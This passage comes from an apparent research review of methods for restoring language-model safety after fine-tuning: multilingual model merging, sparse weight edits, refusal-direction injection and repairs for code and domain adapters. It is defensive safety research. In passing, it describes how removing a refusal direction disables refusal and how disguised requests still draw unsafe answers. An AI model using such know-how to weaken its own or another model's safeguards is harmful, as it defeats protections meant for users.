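| Layer-wise merge | 12.8 | 31.2 | 48.8 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| Module-wise merge | 15.8 | 32.0 | 44.3 | 33.5 | 31.4 |

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors of both models to the original model. TIES first discards the smallest changes, and where the two models moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the larger change. DARE, which Bhardwaj and colleagues also used, randomly drops some changes and rescales the rest.

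All six merges made the models safer in every language, but the improvement varied across languages much more for some merges than for others. The layer-wise merge lowered the rate by 45.1 points in Korean but only 9.7 in Swahili, while TIES lowered it by 15.4 to 21.4 points in every language. Judged by the size of the drop, TIES was the most even method in the table and the layer-wise merge the least, although the layer-wise merge had the better average.

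The layer-wise merge's advantage over the fixed swap is also doubtful. Their averages differ by a tenth of a point, because the layer-wise merge did 10.8 points better in Korean and 8 points worse in Swahili. Shin and Hwang report that it won 14 of 20 comparisons across both models. But those 20 include four averages and count each set of answers twice, once for each judge, so they cover only eight pairs of model and language. Both judges favour the layer-wise merge in four pairs (Korean and Telugu on each model) and the fixed swap in one, and they disagree about the other three.

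The position of the fixed boundaries also matters. Shin and Hwang tried nine arrangements on one model, which appears from matching scores to be the Bengali Llama model. The unsafe-response rate, as measured by Qwen3Guard, their other judge, ranged from 17.8 to 30.2 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for the layer-wise merge. The safest arrangement took the bottom six and top four layers from the language model, and it scored only about 1.5 points lower than the layer-wise merge on general ability.

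The English safety model roughly limits what any merge can achieve, since it is the source of the added safety. In Korean, its unsafe-response rate was 46.1 points lower than the language model's, and the layer-wise merge closed 98 percent of that gap. The merge closed 94 percent of the gap in Telugu, 63 percent in Bengali and 39 percent in Swahili. The safety gains therefore varied both because English safety training helped some languages more than others and because the merge retained a different share of that benefit in each language.

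### Qwen 3: an English improvement that did not reach Swahili

On Qwen 3 8B, the same 2,000 English examples cut the unsafe-response rate in English from 21.9 to 1.9 percent. In Swahili, the rate rose from 72.9 to 75.8 percent, which could be chance with 315 prompts. The rates in Bengali and Telugu also barely changed, and the rate in Korean fell from 10.7 to 6.6 percent.

The safety model showed no benefit in Swahili, so merging had none to transfer. The language-tuned Qwen answered 73.4 percent of the Swahili prompts unsafely, and the six merged versions ranged from 73.0 to 77.5 percent. A developer who tested the safety model only in English would have seen a 20-point improvement and missed this failure.

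Other training studies make the Qwen result less surprising. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that English-only alignment doesn't ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and that safety transfers better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. Safety data in more languages isn't always enough either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on another model's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The trained model's average rate of unsafe responses on MultiJail in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese rose from 8.0 to 14.1 percent.

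### Two judges, the same answers

Qwen3Guard is a classifier that Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained to label unsafe text. The next table compares its labels with Gemma's. Each cell gives the unsafe-response rates of the original, language-tuned and layer-wise merged models, in that order.

| Model and language | Gemma judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 37.8 → 57.9 → 12.8 | 36.1 → 54.8 → 11.8 |
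| Llama, Bengali | 42.8 → 50.0 → 31.2 | 36.6 → 36.9 → 24.8 |
| Llama, Swahili | 55.9 → 58.5 → 48.8 | 14.7 → 17.8 → 13.6 |
| Llama, Telugu | 47.4 → 49.3 → 32.6 | 42.8 → 41.8 → 24.5 |
| Qwen, Korean | 10.7 → 44.6 → 6.4 | 11.0 → 40.1 → 6.8 |
| Qwen, Bengali | 32.0 → 36.8 → 26.3 | 17.0 → 20.1 → 15.7 |
| Qwen, Swahili | 72.9 → 73.4 → 74.3 | 27.2 → 27.9 → 29.9 |
| Qwen, Telugu | 50.0 → 52.8 → 45.5 | 33.5 → 41.2 → 33.7 |

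The two judges nearly agree in Korean. In Swahili, one puts the original Llama's rate at 55.9 percent and the other at 14.7 percent, so they disagreed on at least 41 of every 100 answers.

Shin and Hwang checked both judges against human annotators on 50 prompts per language, translating the answers into Korean for the annotators. Qwen3Guard matched the human labels for every Korean answer, 86 percent of the Bengali and Telugu answers, and 70 percent of the Swahili ones. Gemma matched 88 percent in Korean, 80 percent in Bengali, 76 percent in Telugu and 64 percent in Swahili. In Swahili the judges differ by three answers, too few to show which is better. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) includes a Telugu comparison in which raw agreement on safety was 78 percent but no better than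 chance.

Qwen3Guard's training data may be part of the reason. Korean made up 9.9 percent of it, the third-largest share after Chinese and English. Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are not among the 13 languages that Qwen lists separately, and all other languages together made up 5.6 percent.

Incoherent answers are another likely cause. Deng and colleagues labelled answers to MultiJail as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or unnatural text), but Shin and Hwang's annotators could choose only safe or unsafe. Some answers are hard to label either way, including one that Shin and Hwang present as a safety improvement. Asked in Swahili how to ruin a colleague's reputation, the merged Llama model replied, in literal translation, "No, I can give information about ways to harm" a person, and then offered advice on a respectful workplace. This was presumably a refusal missing its negation.

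The invalid label seems to change the results a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used it with GPT-4o as the judge and reported that the untuned Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers 8.0 percent of the time, averaged over Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. The Swahili rate was therefore at most 24 percent, which would require every Bengali and Javanese answer to be safe. Shin and Hwang, with Gemma as the judge, reported a Swahili rate of 72.9 percent for the same model and benchmark. The label may not explain the whole gap, because the two teams may have generated their answers differently.

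Under both judges, merging made the Korean models much safer and the Bengali and Telugu Llama models clearly safer, but it did nothing useful for Qwen in Swahili. Llama's improvement in Swahili is less certain, because the 4.2-point drop measured by Qwen3Guard could be chance. Both judges' scores also indicate that the merge passed on nearly all of the safety model's advantage in Korean and Telugu, but only part of it in Bengali and Swahili (60 and 56 percent by Qwen3Guard's figures).

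The residual rates are less consistent between judges. With Gemma as the judge, the merged Llama is by far the least safe in Swahili, with a residual rate of 48.8 percent compared with 12.8 percent in Korean. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, it is almost as safe in Swahili as in Korean, at 13.6 and 11.8 percent. If even coverage means the same residual rate in every language, coverage of these two languages could be called very uneven or nearly even, depending on the judge.

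A breakdown by type of harm, apparently based on Qwen3Guard's labels, gives some reason to doubt the more favourable reading. Of the 18 categories, none got worse from the original Llama to the module-wise merge in Korean, Bengali or Telugu. In Swahili, seven improved, six stayed the same and five got worse, including weapons and misinformation. Many categories contain only a few prompts, so the individual changes mean little, but a low overall rate in Swahili evidently didn't come from a consistent improvement.

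### Safety added from another model

The merged models received safety from a model with extra safety training and could end up safer than the original, so most of these results do not strictly measure restoration. On Llama, under the Gemma judge, the recovery fraction is 224 percent in Korean and 879 percent in Telugu. The Telugu figure means little, because language tuning had raised the rate by only 1.9 points under Gemma and lowered it slightly under Qwen3Guard.

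The Korean Qwen 3 model comes closest to a real test of restoration. Language tuning raised its unsafe-response rate from 10.7 to 44.6 percent, and the layer-wise merge lowered it to 6.4 percent, reversing 113 percent of the increase. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the figure is 114 percent. This is good evidence that merging can reverse a large loss of safety outside English. But Deng and colleagues class Korean as a medium-resource language, and none of the three low-resource languages lost enough safety for a comparable test.

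Differences in training settings make the languages harder to compare. On Llama, Shin and Hwang used a learning rate (the size of each training step) for Korean that was six times the rate for Bengali and Telugu and ten times the rate for Swahili. That could partly explain why the Korean model lost the most safety, but it can't be the whole explanation. On Qwen, the Korean, Bengali and Telugu models had the same learning rate, and only the Korean one lost more than five points under the Gemma judge.

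The merges kept the language models' general ability, but language tuning had added little. It lowered Llama's average score on a multilingual knowledge test from 37.3 to 35.3 and on maths from 51.5 to 48.8, and raised its reading comprehension score from 55.1 to 56.3. (The paper prints 50.1 for the original model's reading score, but the scores for the four languages average 55.1.) The layer-wise merge scored 36.0 on knowledge, 50.2 on maths and 56.2 on reading. The unmerged English safety model scored only about two points lower than the merge on each test and gave fewer unsafe answers, so the case for merging is fairly weak on these measures. A fluency test might have shown more benefit from language tuning. Shin and Hwang did not measure over-refusal or how often the merged models replied in the user's language.

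MultiJail's prompts were also first written in English, so they mostly cover harms that English speakers thought of. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that translated benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture. In one example, a model recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe. The review covers only three methods that edit a model's internals to improve safety in low-resource languages, including this merging method.

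### Other multilingual merges

In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) merged in the opposite direction, adding a language to an aligned model. They trained the unaligned base version of Google's Gemma 3 on Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and separately on Māori. They combined each result with the aligned version, using the same arithmetic as the chat vector but scaling both parts. On ToxiGen, where higher scores are better, the aligned four-billion-parameter model scored 81.5, the Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged model 77.6, so merging made up about 90 percent of the difference. But ToxiGen and the other two safety tests were in English and measured toxicity and bias, not refusal. Zamir and colleagues doubt that merging alone would guarantee safety across languages.

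An older study suggests that safety data in the target languages would make coverage more even. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) merged a safety-tuned and a general-purpose version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. Their safety data covered all six languages they tested: English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. With SLERP, which blends weights along an arc instead of a straight line, the merged model gave 51 to 65 percent fewer harmful answers than the original, depending on the language. With Shin and Hwang's layer-wise Llama merge, the reduction ranged from 13 to 66 percent across languages under the Gemma judge.

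The merging method still made a difference. With TIES, the method whose reductions varied least across languages on Llama, Aakanksha and colleagues measured reductions from 33 percent in Spanish to 58 percent in English. The two studies are also only roughly comparable, because they used different models, judges and prompts, and none of the six languages has as little text available as Swahili. A direct test would repeat Shin and Hwang's merges with a safety model trained in Swahili.

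## Weight edits aimed at other languages, and why transfer varies

Most of the repairs described so far used English data to restore safety. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, February 2026) instead computed an edit from harmful prompts in the less safe languages themselves. The edit changed a small set of weights so that a harmful prompt in Bengali, for example, would produce roughly the same internal activity as its English counterpart.

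### How Sparse Weight Editing works

In each layer's feed-forward module, a weight matrix multiplies the incoming activations, and each column of the matrix produces one number. Liang and colleagues treated each column as a neuron and looked for "safety neurons", which respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. For each neuron $j$ they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, which gives a difference $\Delta_j$. A neuron qualified if it passed either of two tests:

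$$\frac{\Delta_j - \mu_\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta} > 2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\Delta_j}{\mathrm{sd}_j} > 1$$

Here $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences across the layer, and $\mathrm{sd}_j$ is the spread of the neuron's own activations. A neuron passes the left-hand test if it stands out from the rest of its layer, and the right-hand test if it consistently separates the two kinds of prompt.

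A neuron could pass both tests by responding to violent words, without affecting refusal. But amplifying the English safety neurons in a running model made harmful answers rarer in several languages, so the neurons evidently do affect safety. The benefit varied by language, so the researchers went on to edit the weights.

Let $W$ be the columns of the weight matrix that belong to safety neurons. Let $X_h$ hold the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in low-resource languages, $X_b$ its inputs for harmless prompts, and $Y$ the activity that the harmful prompts produce in English. The gap to close is $D = Y - X_h W$. The edit $E$, which they add to $W$, minimises

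$$\lVert X_h E - D \rVert_F^2 + \beta \lVert X_b E \rVert_F^2 + \eta \lVert E \rVert_F^2, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(E) \le k$$

The first term closes the gap, the second penalizes changes to the activity on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The rank limit restricts the edit to at most $k$ directions, to keep it from overfitting a small set of prompts. The formula leaves out the nonlinear step that follows the multiplication, so even a perfect solution would match the English activity only approximately.

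Without the rank limit this is ordinary regularised least squares, and the solution is

$$M = Q^{-1} X_h^\top D, \qquad Q = X_h^\top X_h + \beta X_b^\top X_b + \eta I$$

The researchers impose the limit by factoring $Q$ as $R^\top R$, computing $RM$, keeping only its $k$ largest singular components, and multiplying the result by $R^{-1}$. They multiply by $R$ first because errors in some directions matter more than errors in others. The calculation takes one pass and requires no training.

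A version with single numbers shows the main trade-off. Suppose harmful prompts give an input of 2, harmless prompts give an input of 1, the gap is 4, $\beta$ is 1 and $\eta$ is negligible. Then

$$E = \frac{2 \times 4}{2^2 + 1^2} = 1.6$$

and the edit closes 3.2 of the gap, or 80 percent. If harmless prompts also gave an input of 2, $E$ would be 1 and the edit would close only half the gap. The method can do less in a language where the model represents harmful and harmless prompts alike.

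### Results in eight languages

Liang and colleagues translated 313 harmful English prompts into seven languages and used Qwen3Guard to count unsafe answers. The table shows the counts before and after the edit for the smallest Llama model and the largest Qwen model they tested.

| Test language | Llama-3.2-1B | Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | −100% | 16 → 3 | −81% |
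| Chinese | 61 → 27 | −56% | 12 → 5 | −58% |
| Vietnamese | 31 → 4 | −87% | 21 → 6 | −71% |
| Indonesian | 104 → 38 | −63% | 21 → 6 | −71% |
| Thai | 69 → 30 | −57% | 27 → 12 | −56% |
| Japanese | 149 → 81 | −46% | 39 → 9 | −77% |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | +6% | 48 → 24 | −50% |
| Bengali | 179 → 144 | −20% | 98 → 60 | −39% |

These were aligned originals, not models that fine-tuning had damaged, so the results are only indirect evidence about restoration.

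On Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali had the largest absolute drop in unsafe answers but the smallest proportional drop. After the edit, 19 percent of answers in Bengali were still unsafe, compared with 1 percent in English, and the edited model was still far less safe in Bengali than the unedited model was in English. Bengali also had the smallest proportional improvement in the three other Qwen models with at least 1.5 billion parameters.

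The rise of six answers in Hebrew could easily be chance. But the count also rose on Llama-3.2-3B, from 39 to 46, so there is no sign that the edit helped either Llama model in Hebrew. The researchers computed the edit from prompts they had translated into all of the test languages, so a lack of Hebrew data can't be the reason. They call their test "zero-shot" because the test prompts were new.

Training did not reliably solve the problem either. The researchers compared their edit with MPO, a training method designed to narrow the safety gap between English and other languages. MPO lowered the Bengali count on Qwen2.5-7B to 25, or to 11 when combined with the edit, but it raised the Hebrew count on Llama-3.2-1B to 135.

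The exact choice of neurons seems to matter little. With neurons chosen by a different method, Llama-3.2-1B's average unsafe-response rate fell from 28.3 to 14.9 percent, slightly lower than the 17.5 percent from the researchers' own selection. Changing the rank limit from 4 to 512 also made little difference. General ability mostly held up (Qwen2.5-7B's maths score went from 32.0 to 31.6), but the researchers did not measure over-refusal.

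### ROSI: one direction, two languages

*Turning the Spell Around*, by Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, describes a simpler edit called ROSI (rank-one safety injection), which needs prompts in only one language. They computed a refusal direction $\hat r$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then changed every matrix that writes into the activations:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat r\, \bar w^\top$$

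Here $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $x$, the product $\bar w^\top x$ is the average entry of the unedited matrix's output, so the edit pushes the activations along $\hat r$ by $\alpha$ times that average. The push varies with the input, but the formula does not tie it to whether the prompt is harmful. Arditi and colleagues had removed the same kind of direction as $\hat r$ to disable refusal.

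The researchers computed one vector from English prompts and another from Arabic translations, and tested each in both languages. The table gives the percentage of CatQA's harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Tested in | No edit | English vector | Arabic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 79.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| | Arabic | 71.8 | 86.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
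| | Arabic | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | English | 81.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| | Arabic | 34.6 | 77.8 | 50.9 |

For Llama, the choice of language hardly mattered, and Qwen had almost no room to improve. Yi is the most informative case, because its English vector worked much better in Arabic than its Arabic vector did. The Arabic vector brought English refusals to 100 percent, so it wasn't simply a bad vector. Evidently, a vector made from a language's own prompts is not always the best one for that language.

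These models were also the original aligned versions, so they had no lost safety to restore. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested restoration once, in English only, and ROSI did poorly. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a benign instruction dataset, lowered its refusal rate from 99.8 to 82.7 percent. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate to 85.5 percent, recovering 16 percent of the loss. Safe LoRA, the projection method, reached 95.5 percent, and applying ROSI before fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6 percent.

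One possible reason is that ROSI normally takes its direction from the model it edits, and fine-tuning may have blurred that direction. The researchers met a similar problem with the Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. When the researchers told a three-billion-parameter Dolphin model to refuse harmful requests while they computed the direction, ROSI raised its refusals from 50 to 86 percent. Without that instruction, ROSI lowered them to 33.6 percent. An edit that works well in two languages on an aligned model can therefore still be a weak repair for a fine-tuned one.

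### Evidence for a shared refusal direction

One explanation for ROSI's success in both languages is that a model uses much the same refusal direction in every language. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). Removing the English direction from a model's activations made it comply with harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

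Those experiments are causal evidence because the researchers changed the activations and observed the result. They also found that the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. This finding is descriptive, and it is somewhat weaker than it looks because, before computing each direction, they discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. The similarity therefore applies to prompts on which refusal already worked.

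If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models are less safe outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages. On a standard measure of how distinct two clusters are, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But separation, at least on this measure, is a poor guide to which languages are unsafe, because the model complied with 83 percent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German, where it separated the prompts less clearly.

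Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. Compliance fell by about twice as many percentage points in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian, but it remained much higher in both.

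Transfer the other way, into English, depended on the language. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93 percent, but removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33 percent, and removing the Bashkir direction left it at 6 percent, close to where it started. The Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles at the layer Ivanova used, but they were more alike several layers later. A study that measures every language at a single layer could therefore miss a signal at another layer. The Bashkir figures are the least certain, because Ivanova relied on machine translation and was least confident in checking Bashkir.

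In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer a version of the shared-direction explanation that accounts for uneven results. They tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. The researchers then scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along a harmfulness direction computed from ten high-resource languages. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most low-resource languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

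Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, though some prompts still got answers, and low-resource languages needed larger amounts. Aziz and colleagues had more success with a classifier that decides for each prompt whether to add or remove the direction. They adjusted its threshold with up to 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. This is steering, which changes activations while the model runs. A fixed weight edit does not include a way to make that choice for each prompt.

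### Evidence that languages store safety separately

The competing explanation is that prompts in low-resource languages mostly fail to reach the part of the model that handles safety in English. Liang and colleagues give this as their reason for editing the weights rather than amplifying English neurons. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of safety neurons found in both by the number found in either. This overlap was higher between high-resource languages than in pairs that included a low-resource language. The evidence is correlational, so low overlap could cause poor safety, or both could result from having little training text.

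In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified safety neurons in English and in languages including Chinese, Thai, Bengali and Nepali. They then disabled those that each language shared with English, fewer than 0.3 percent of all neurons. On MultiJail, the average unsafe-response rate outside English rose from 22.1 to 34.0 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 35.1 to 40.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised it to only 23.1 and 36.5 percent, respectively.

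This is causal evidence that the shared neurons contribute to safety outside English, but it doesn't support the stronger claim by Zhang and colleagues that other languages rely "strictly" on them. Disabling all of a language's safety neurons raised unsafe answers by 33 to 36 points on the same benchmark, averaged over a set of languages that included English. Zhang and colleagues' finding that languages with more shared neurons are safer is only a correlation, as is a similar result for multi-layer pathways in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026). Zhang and colleagues searched the attention modules and Liang and colleagues the feed-forward ones, so neither set can include all the neurons involved in safety.

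Two studies from August 2026 compared representations more directly. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, $r_\ell$, and asked how much of the English difference it contained:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}}$$

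A language with the same difference as English would score 100 percent, and one with an unrelated difference would score zero. Across Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, every score lay between −8 and 9 percent except Swahili in Llama, at 27 percent. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave similar results to literal translations, so cultural wording was not the main obstacle.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that the models break words in these languages, especially Amharic, into many fragments, which may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts. Their main scores come from layer 16 in every model, but Ivanova found that the signal can peak at different depths, so a single layer may miss the peak.

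Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic on Llama and Qwen models of similar size. A small retained share can still allow good separation, because a weak signal can rank prompts correctly. But Amharic's share in Llama was negative, which means harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction and chose the layer where removing it reduced refusal most. These choices may explain the difference, though the two teams also used different prompts.

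In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break activations into simpler features. They studied eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, but none as low-resource as Twi. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, features linked to harmful answers pointed in directions similar to those of features that mark the prompt's language. In Gemma, the two sets of features were largely separate. English shared the fewest safety features with other languages, which complicates any method that treats English as the anchor.

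Because of this overlap between safety and language, making a model safer can also change the language it replies in. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones at one layer, the rate of harmful answers fell by two to six percentage points in all three models. Llama kept replying in Vietnamese, but the share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The experiment provides causal evidence, but it covers only one pair of languages and a handful of features. Something similar may have happened when the chat vector made a Chinese model safer but also made it reply in English.

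### What each explanation predicts for a repair

The two explanations partly concern different steps. A model must detect that a request is harmful, and that signal must then produce a refusal. Adding a refusal direction by hand skips the first step. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik therefore suggest that the second step works at least partly the same way across languages, but they don't show that Bashkir prompts trigger it on their own.

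If languages share both steps, an English repair should help in all of them, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's harmfulness score is above 10, and a harmful request originally scores 14 in English and 11 in Swahili. Fine-tuning lowers both scores by 5, to 9 and 6, so the model no longer refuses the request in either language. A repair that adds 5 would fix both, but one that adds 3 brings the scores only to 12 and 9. English then looks fully repaired while Swahili still fails, even though the damage and the repair were the same in both languages.

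This could explain why RESTA, at a fixed strength, recovered a larger share of the lost safety in English than in Chinese or Vietnamese. ROSI's results on Llama are also consistent with a shared direction. If this explanation is right, a stronger edit would let the languages that recovered less catch up.

If harmful prompts in low-resource languages produce only a weak harm signal in the part of the model that English uses, strengthening an English repair should help much less. The repair would reconnect that signal to refusal, and in Swahili there would be little signal to reconnect. Forcing refusals would then require pushing the model toward refusal on every prompt, including harmless ones. The Qwen 3 model that became 20 points safer in English after safety training, but no safer in Swahili, fits this prediction better. So does the layer-wise Llama merge, which passed on less of its English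 safety model's advantage in Swahili than in Korean.

These matches are circumstantial, because no representation study followed a model through fine-tuning and repair. Some results fit neither account well. Sparse Weight Editing used Hebrew prompts to steer Hebrew activity towards English, which should have helped whether or not the direction was shared. It halved the unsafe answers in Hebrew on Qwen2.5-7B but did nothing useful on either Llama model. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that each model family organises safety and language differently, which is consistent with this difference, but they didn't test Hebrew.

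## Code-tuned models and requests for harmful code

The language tests changed the wording of harmful requests, but the answers were still prose explanations. People can also ask for a harmful program, such as one that encrypts a stranger's files. Most tests of repaired code-tuned models, including the RESTA test, leave out such requests.

### EnchTable on code, maths and medical models

In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) repaired public models that other developers had fine-tuned for code, maths and medicine. Like RESTA, EnchTable adds a safety vector, but it trains the vector and sets its strength differently.

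Instead of training the aligned model itself on harmful answers, they trained a linear approximation of it around its starting weights $\theta_a$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_a) + (\theta - \theta_a)^\top \nabla f(x;\theta_a)$$

In this approximation the output changes in proportion to the weights, so the effects of two weight changes simply add up. Wu and colleagues expected a vector trained this way to interfere less with other skills. They then set the strength separately for each model and each layer $l$:

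$$\theta_{\text{restored},\,l} = \theta_{f,\,l} + \beta\,\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{\lVert s \rVert}\,e^{-c_l}\,s_l$$

The ratio scales the safety vector $s$ to the length of the task vector $\Delta$. Multiplying by $\beta$, normally 0.1, then shortens it to a tenth of that length. The score $c_l$ measures how much the strongest directions of the two vectors overlap in that layer. A layer with no overlap gets the full edit, and a layer with a score of 1 gets 37 percent of it.

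The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered unsafely, averaged over four question sets, including CatQA and HarmfulQA. Wu and colleagues' aligned reference model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 3.0 percent unsafely.

| | Code model | Maths model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 80.2 | 47.1 | 8.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8 | 57.6 | 4.8 |
| RESTA | 2.0 | 4.2 | 23.3 |
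| EnchTable, attention modules | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| EnchTable, feed-forward modules | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

RESTA made the code model about as safe as EnchTable did but reduced its coding skill more. The model's average score on two programming tests fell from 67.4 to 61.6 percent with RESTA and to 64.4 percent with EnchTable's feed-forward edit. RESTA nearly tripled the medical model's rate of unsafe responses.

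Not all of these drops count as restoration, because EnchTable can also make models safer when developers fine-tuned them from an unaligned base, which had no safety to restore. The last row of the next table is the cleanest test of restoration. It covers a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that lost its safety during LoRA training on coding conversations. The other rows cover the code model from the first table, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and a Mistral model whose training included code. EnchTable edited only the attention modules in these models.

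| Model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-LLaMA3-8B | 80.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.4 | 57.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| OpenHermes2.5-Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 80.1 | 64.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 27.3 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 5.1 |

In the LoRA test, EnchTable recovered 91 percent of the lost safety, Safe LoRA recovered all of it, and RESTA recovered none. But after Safe LoRA was applied to Qwen2.5-Coder, the model could no longer program or hold a basic conversation.

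RESTA seems to have failed in both cases because its vector was too weak. The model's programming scores were identical before and after the repair, so the vector had apparently changed almost nothing. The same thing happened when Wu and colleagues added their own vector to the code model without scaling it. Matching the vector's size to that of the fine-tuning update may therefore matter more than its exact direction. But the range that works is narrow, at least on the code model, where the unsafe-response rate was below the reference only for $\beta$ between about 0.1 and 0.14 and rose again at higher values.

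None of the four question sets is a coding benchmark. The low rates of unsafe answers also depend on the requests being plainly worded. When Wu and colleagues disguised the requests with misleading claims, the repaired code and maths models still gave unsafe answers 25 to 45 percent of the time.

### Whether each domain needs its own repair

The same RESTA recipe repaired the code model and made the medical one worse, so perhaps different domains need different repairs. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, studied this with LoRA adapters, which people often download from public sites without knowing how their makers trained them. For each of about 80 datasets, they trained two adapters, one on the dataset alone and one with safety examples added. They then trained neural networks to bring the weights of the first kind closer to those of the second, a method they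 call Neural Weight Translation.

One network makes small corrections, and another makes large ones that tend to erase expertise. A third network, the router, sets the blend of the two for each weight matrix. Repairing a new adapter requires no data or further training, but each base model needs its own set of networks.

Arazzi and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the average unsafe-response rate fell from about 70 to about 13 percent. The final rate ranged from 7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 23 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. They used base models that had never learned to refuse, so this isn't quite restoration. They measured success against the adapters trained with safety data.

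The eight domains were academic subjects, biomedicine, chemistry, finance, law, maths, medicine and physics, and did not include code. Arazzi and colleagues plotted the unsafe-response rates by domain without giving the numbers, but they did report some refusal rates. The repaired models refused 96 percent of harmful medical requests and 77 percent of those in chemistry. In physics and law they refused only about as often as with the cautious network alone, when the rates were 32 percent for physics and 13 percent for law. These low rates overstate the danger because many of the answers gave no harmful help and were just stock legal text or lists of physical constants.

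To compare the repairs, Arazzi and colleagues subtracted each unsafe adapter's update from that of its safe counterpart:

$$D^{(d)} = \Delta W^{(d)}_{\text{safe}} - \Delta W^{(d)}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

If every domain $d$ needed the same repair, these differences would point the same way and have a cosine similarity near 1. Over 5,488 comparisons between domains in Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.028, so the repairs were almost at right angles (about 88 degrees). An adapter and its own safe version had a cosine of 0.207, so some similarity is visible when it exists. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single fixed direction can repair every adapter.

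The conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because the 0.207 compares two adapters rather than two repairs. A useful comparison would be between repairs for two datasets in the same domain, or for two training runs on the same dataset. If those were also nearly at right angles, the cause would be randomness in training rather than the domain. Training may also find a different repair each time even though one common repair would work. In EnchTable's experiments, a single vector brought all three Llama models (code, maths and medical) to 3 percent or less. Quite different weight edits can evidently have much the same effect on refusal, since Arazzi and colleagues found that their repairs moved the models' activations along a single refusal direction, and much further for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

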